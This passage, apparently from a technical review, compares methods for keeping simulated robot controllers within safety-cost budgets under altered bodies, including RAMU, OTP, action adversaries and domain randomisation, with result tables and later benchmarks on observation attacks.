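Queeney and Benosman use random virtual states instead of the worst ones, in a method called Risk-Averse Model Uncertainty (RAMU). For every stored step, it draws five sets of random changes, each of up to 20% per coordinate, and computes the estimated value after each. It then sorts the five estimates from worst to best and averages them with the weights

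w_i = g(i/5) − g((i−1)/5), where g(u) = Φ(Φ⁻¹(u) + 0.75)

and Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The weights come to about 46%, 23%, 15%, 10% and 6%. If the five cost estimates are 60, 50, 40, 30 and 20, their plain average is 40 and the weighted average is about 49. The result is more pessimistic than the average but less so than the worst case.

RAMU needs larger changes than OTP because random changes rarely combine in the most harmful way. In a state with 20 coordinates, the chance that a random draw shifts all of them in the harmful direction is about one in a million, whereas OTP uses networks to search for that combination. In the two tasks where Queeney and Benosman varied the size of the changes, larger changes made the policies meet the budget more reliably but lowered their reward.

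Domain randomisation trains on many simulated bodies and maximises the average return. The version closest to the tests varied the tested parameter over the middle half of its test range, for example from 0.875 to 1.125 for the pole's length. The other version varied a parameter different from the one tested, either the pole's mass or the friction at the walking robots' feet.

The table combines the results of both studies. Reward and cost are relative to ordinary safe training.

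| Training method | Tests within budget | Reward | Cost | Needs an adversary on the robot | Needs varied simulators |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary safe training | 51% | 1.00 | 1.00 | no | no |
| Action adversary, α = 0.1 | 88% | 0.95 | 0.28 | yes | no |
| Action adversary, α = 0.05 | 82% | 1.05 | 0.48 | yes | no |
| OTP | 87% | 1.06 | 0.34 | no | no |
| RAMU | 80% | 1.08 | 0.51 | no | no |
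| RAMU with a plain average | 74% | 1.05 | 0.67 | no | no |
| Randomisation, right parameter | 76% | 1.14 | 0.72 | no | yes |
| Randomisation, wrong parameter | 55% | 1.02 | 1.02 | no | yes |

OTP and the stronger action adversary met the budget about equally often. OTP earned more reward and had the lowest cost during training, but of the three measures in the table, only the difference in reward was statistically significant. OTP did better than the stronger adversary on the Cartpole and Walker tasks, while the adversary did well on the Quadruped.

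Randomising the right parameter gave the highest reward but met the budget less often than OTP, RAMU or either adversary. This is to be expected from a method that maximises an average, since a few high-cost bodies hardly affect the average. In Walker Run and Quadruped Run, the violations appeared mainly on bodies outside the training range. Randomising the wrong parameter hardly helped. In Cartpole Swingup, where training with different pole masses gives no experience of how a longer pole falls, it led to more violations than ordinary training.

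Like the action adversary, OTP and RAMU don't require the designer to guess the right parameter, and they also leave the robot undisturbed. Their guarantees don't cover all the tests either. For the same cart motion, the shortest test pole's angular acceleration is a third greater than the normal pole's, but OTP changes a coordinate's movement by at most 4% and RAMU by at most 20%. At the ends of the test range, all three methods were tested on bodies outside the sets they trained for.

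### Protection or general caution?

Since the policies stayed within the budget on bodies that the adversary could not imitate, they may simply have learned to stay further below the limit. Training with a smaller budget and no adversary could have the same effect. For example, an ordinary policy might have a cost of 90 on the normal robot but 50% more, 135, on an altered one, which exceeds the budget of 100. Training it with a budget of 60 instead might reduce the cost on the altered robot to 90.

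Neither study compares training with an adversary to ordinary training on a reduced budget. If the reduced budget also led to policies that met the original budget in 88% of the tests with 0.95 times the reward, the adversary would have only made the policy more cautious. If ordinary training had to give up much more reward to meet the original budget that often, training with the adversary would have helped the policy learn where caution is worth the lost reward.

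Much of the protection can come from sources other than a worst-case opponent. RAMU with a plain average, which has no pessimism, raised the share of tests within the budget from 51% to 74%. Risk weights added only another 6 percentage points, so most of RAMU's gain came from random variation in the virtual next states. An action adversary also adds variation, but neither study includes a comparison with random overrides, and neither do the 2019 experiments.

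The underlying algorithm also had a considerable effect. When Queeney and colleagues replaced CRPO with a Lagrangian method, ordinary safe training met the budget in 62% of the tests instead of 51%, a larger difference than the one between the two override probabilities. OTP rose from 87% to 92%. However, the Lagrangian method did worse during training, when ordinary policies met the budget only 85% of the time. Queeney and colleagues tried it only with ordinary training and OTP, so the ranking of the other methods might depend on CRPO.

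### Would the result hold for a broken motor?

The tests changed the bodies but not the motors, so they don't show whether the policies would stay within the budget after a lasting actuator fault. The answer may differ for such a fault. Suppose a cart moves at 1 metre per second and can brake at 2 metres per second squared, so it needs 0.25 metres to stop. If an adversary pushes it forwards at full force in 10% of the steps, the average braking falls by a fifth and the cart needs about 0.31 metres. With a motor at half strength, it needs 0.5 metres. A policy that has learned to brake 0.35 metres before the edge of the permitted range would stop the cart in time under typical overrides, but not with the weak motor.

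For the Walker, the same fault could even reduce the cost, because the limit is on joint speed and a weak motor accelerates a joint more slowly. The robot may then fall without exceeding the limit. However, a joint without any power may swing freely and move too fast. Whether a fault pushes the cost over budget therefore depends on what the cost measures, and good results with altered torsos don't show whether the limit would hold under a fault.

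### Later tests of constrained controllers

Benchmarks now make it easier to combine such tests. *Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) offers more than sixty simulated tasks, nine of them with safety limits such as a maximum velocity. It can disturb observations, actions or the environment at every step, at intervals or once per episode, though some tasks don't support every disturbance.

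*RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compares 17 robust methods, including RAMU, but none that trains against an action adversary, so it can't directly confirm or refute the 2023 pattern. Under changed actions, the leading online method was one that trains against false observations, so it isn't safe to assume that a method works best on the disturbance it was built for.

Chen and colleagues also trained a simulated robot arm to open a drawer with a budget for exceeding its joint limits. Domain randomisation performed as well as SPiDR, which predicts the next state with several randomised models and adds a penalty where their predictions differ. But SPiDR stayed within the budget in 84% of episodes, while domain randomisation never did. On a humanoid robot with delayed actions, the two policies with the highest scores had a survival rate of only about a quarter.

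Like the 2023 studies, these results show that a high reward doesn't mean a policy respects its cost limit. But they make randomisation look weaker than it is, because the randomised policy was trained without a cost constraint. In the 2023 comparison, randomisation used CRPO like every other method and met the budget in 76% of the tests.

Attacks on a controller's observations are a closer parallel to the cost-maximising adversary. In *TCRL*, Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026) trained controllers for a ball and a car against an attacker that falsifies observations to raise the cost. They tested the controllers without an attack, with the same kind of attack, and with a new one whose disturbances can build up from step to step. In each cell of the table, the first number is for ordinary constrained training and the second is for training against the attacker.

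| Task | Reward, no attack | Cost, no attack | Cost, same attack | Cost, new attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball-Circle | 808 → 559 | 7.8 → 0.8 | 76.4 → 8.6 | 75.4 → 25.3 |
| Ball-Run | 1132 → 1008 | 4.6 → 0.0 | 10.6 → 4.6 | 241.5 → 29.3 |
| Car-Circle | 175 → 154 | 0.2 → 3.7 | 25.6 → 2.7 | 2.7 → 2.8 |
| Car-Run | 814 → 762 | 0.0 → 0.0 | 282.0 → 0.4 | 30.8 → 0.4 |

As with the stronger action adversary, the policies received less reward, 6% to 31% less without an attack. Their cost under the attack used in training fell in all four tasks. This protection carried over to the new attack in three tasks, though in both ball tasks the cost stayed well above that under the training attack. In Car-Circle, the protection didn't carry over at all, and the cost without an attack rose.

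The new attack may not be a severe test. It is meant to lower the reward as well as raise the cost, but the controller that Xu and colleagues designed to resist it earned a reward of 900 in Car-Run under the attack and only 760 without it. The attacker also changes the controller's observations, not the motors or the body, so the results show only that uneven protection and lost reward also occur with another kind of cost-maximising adversary.
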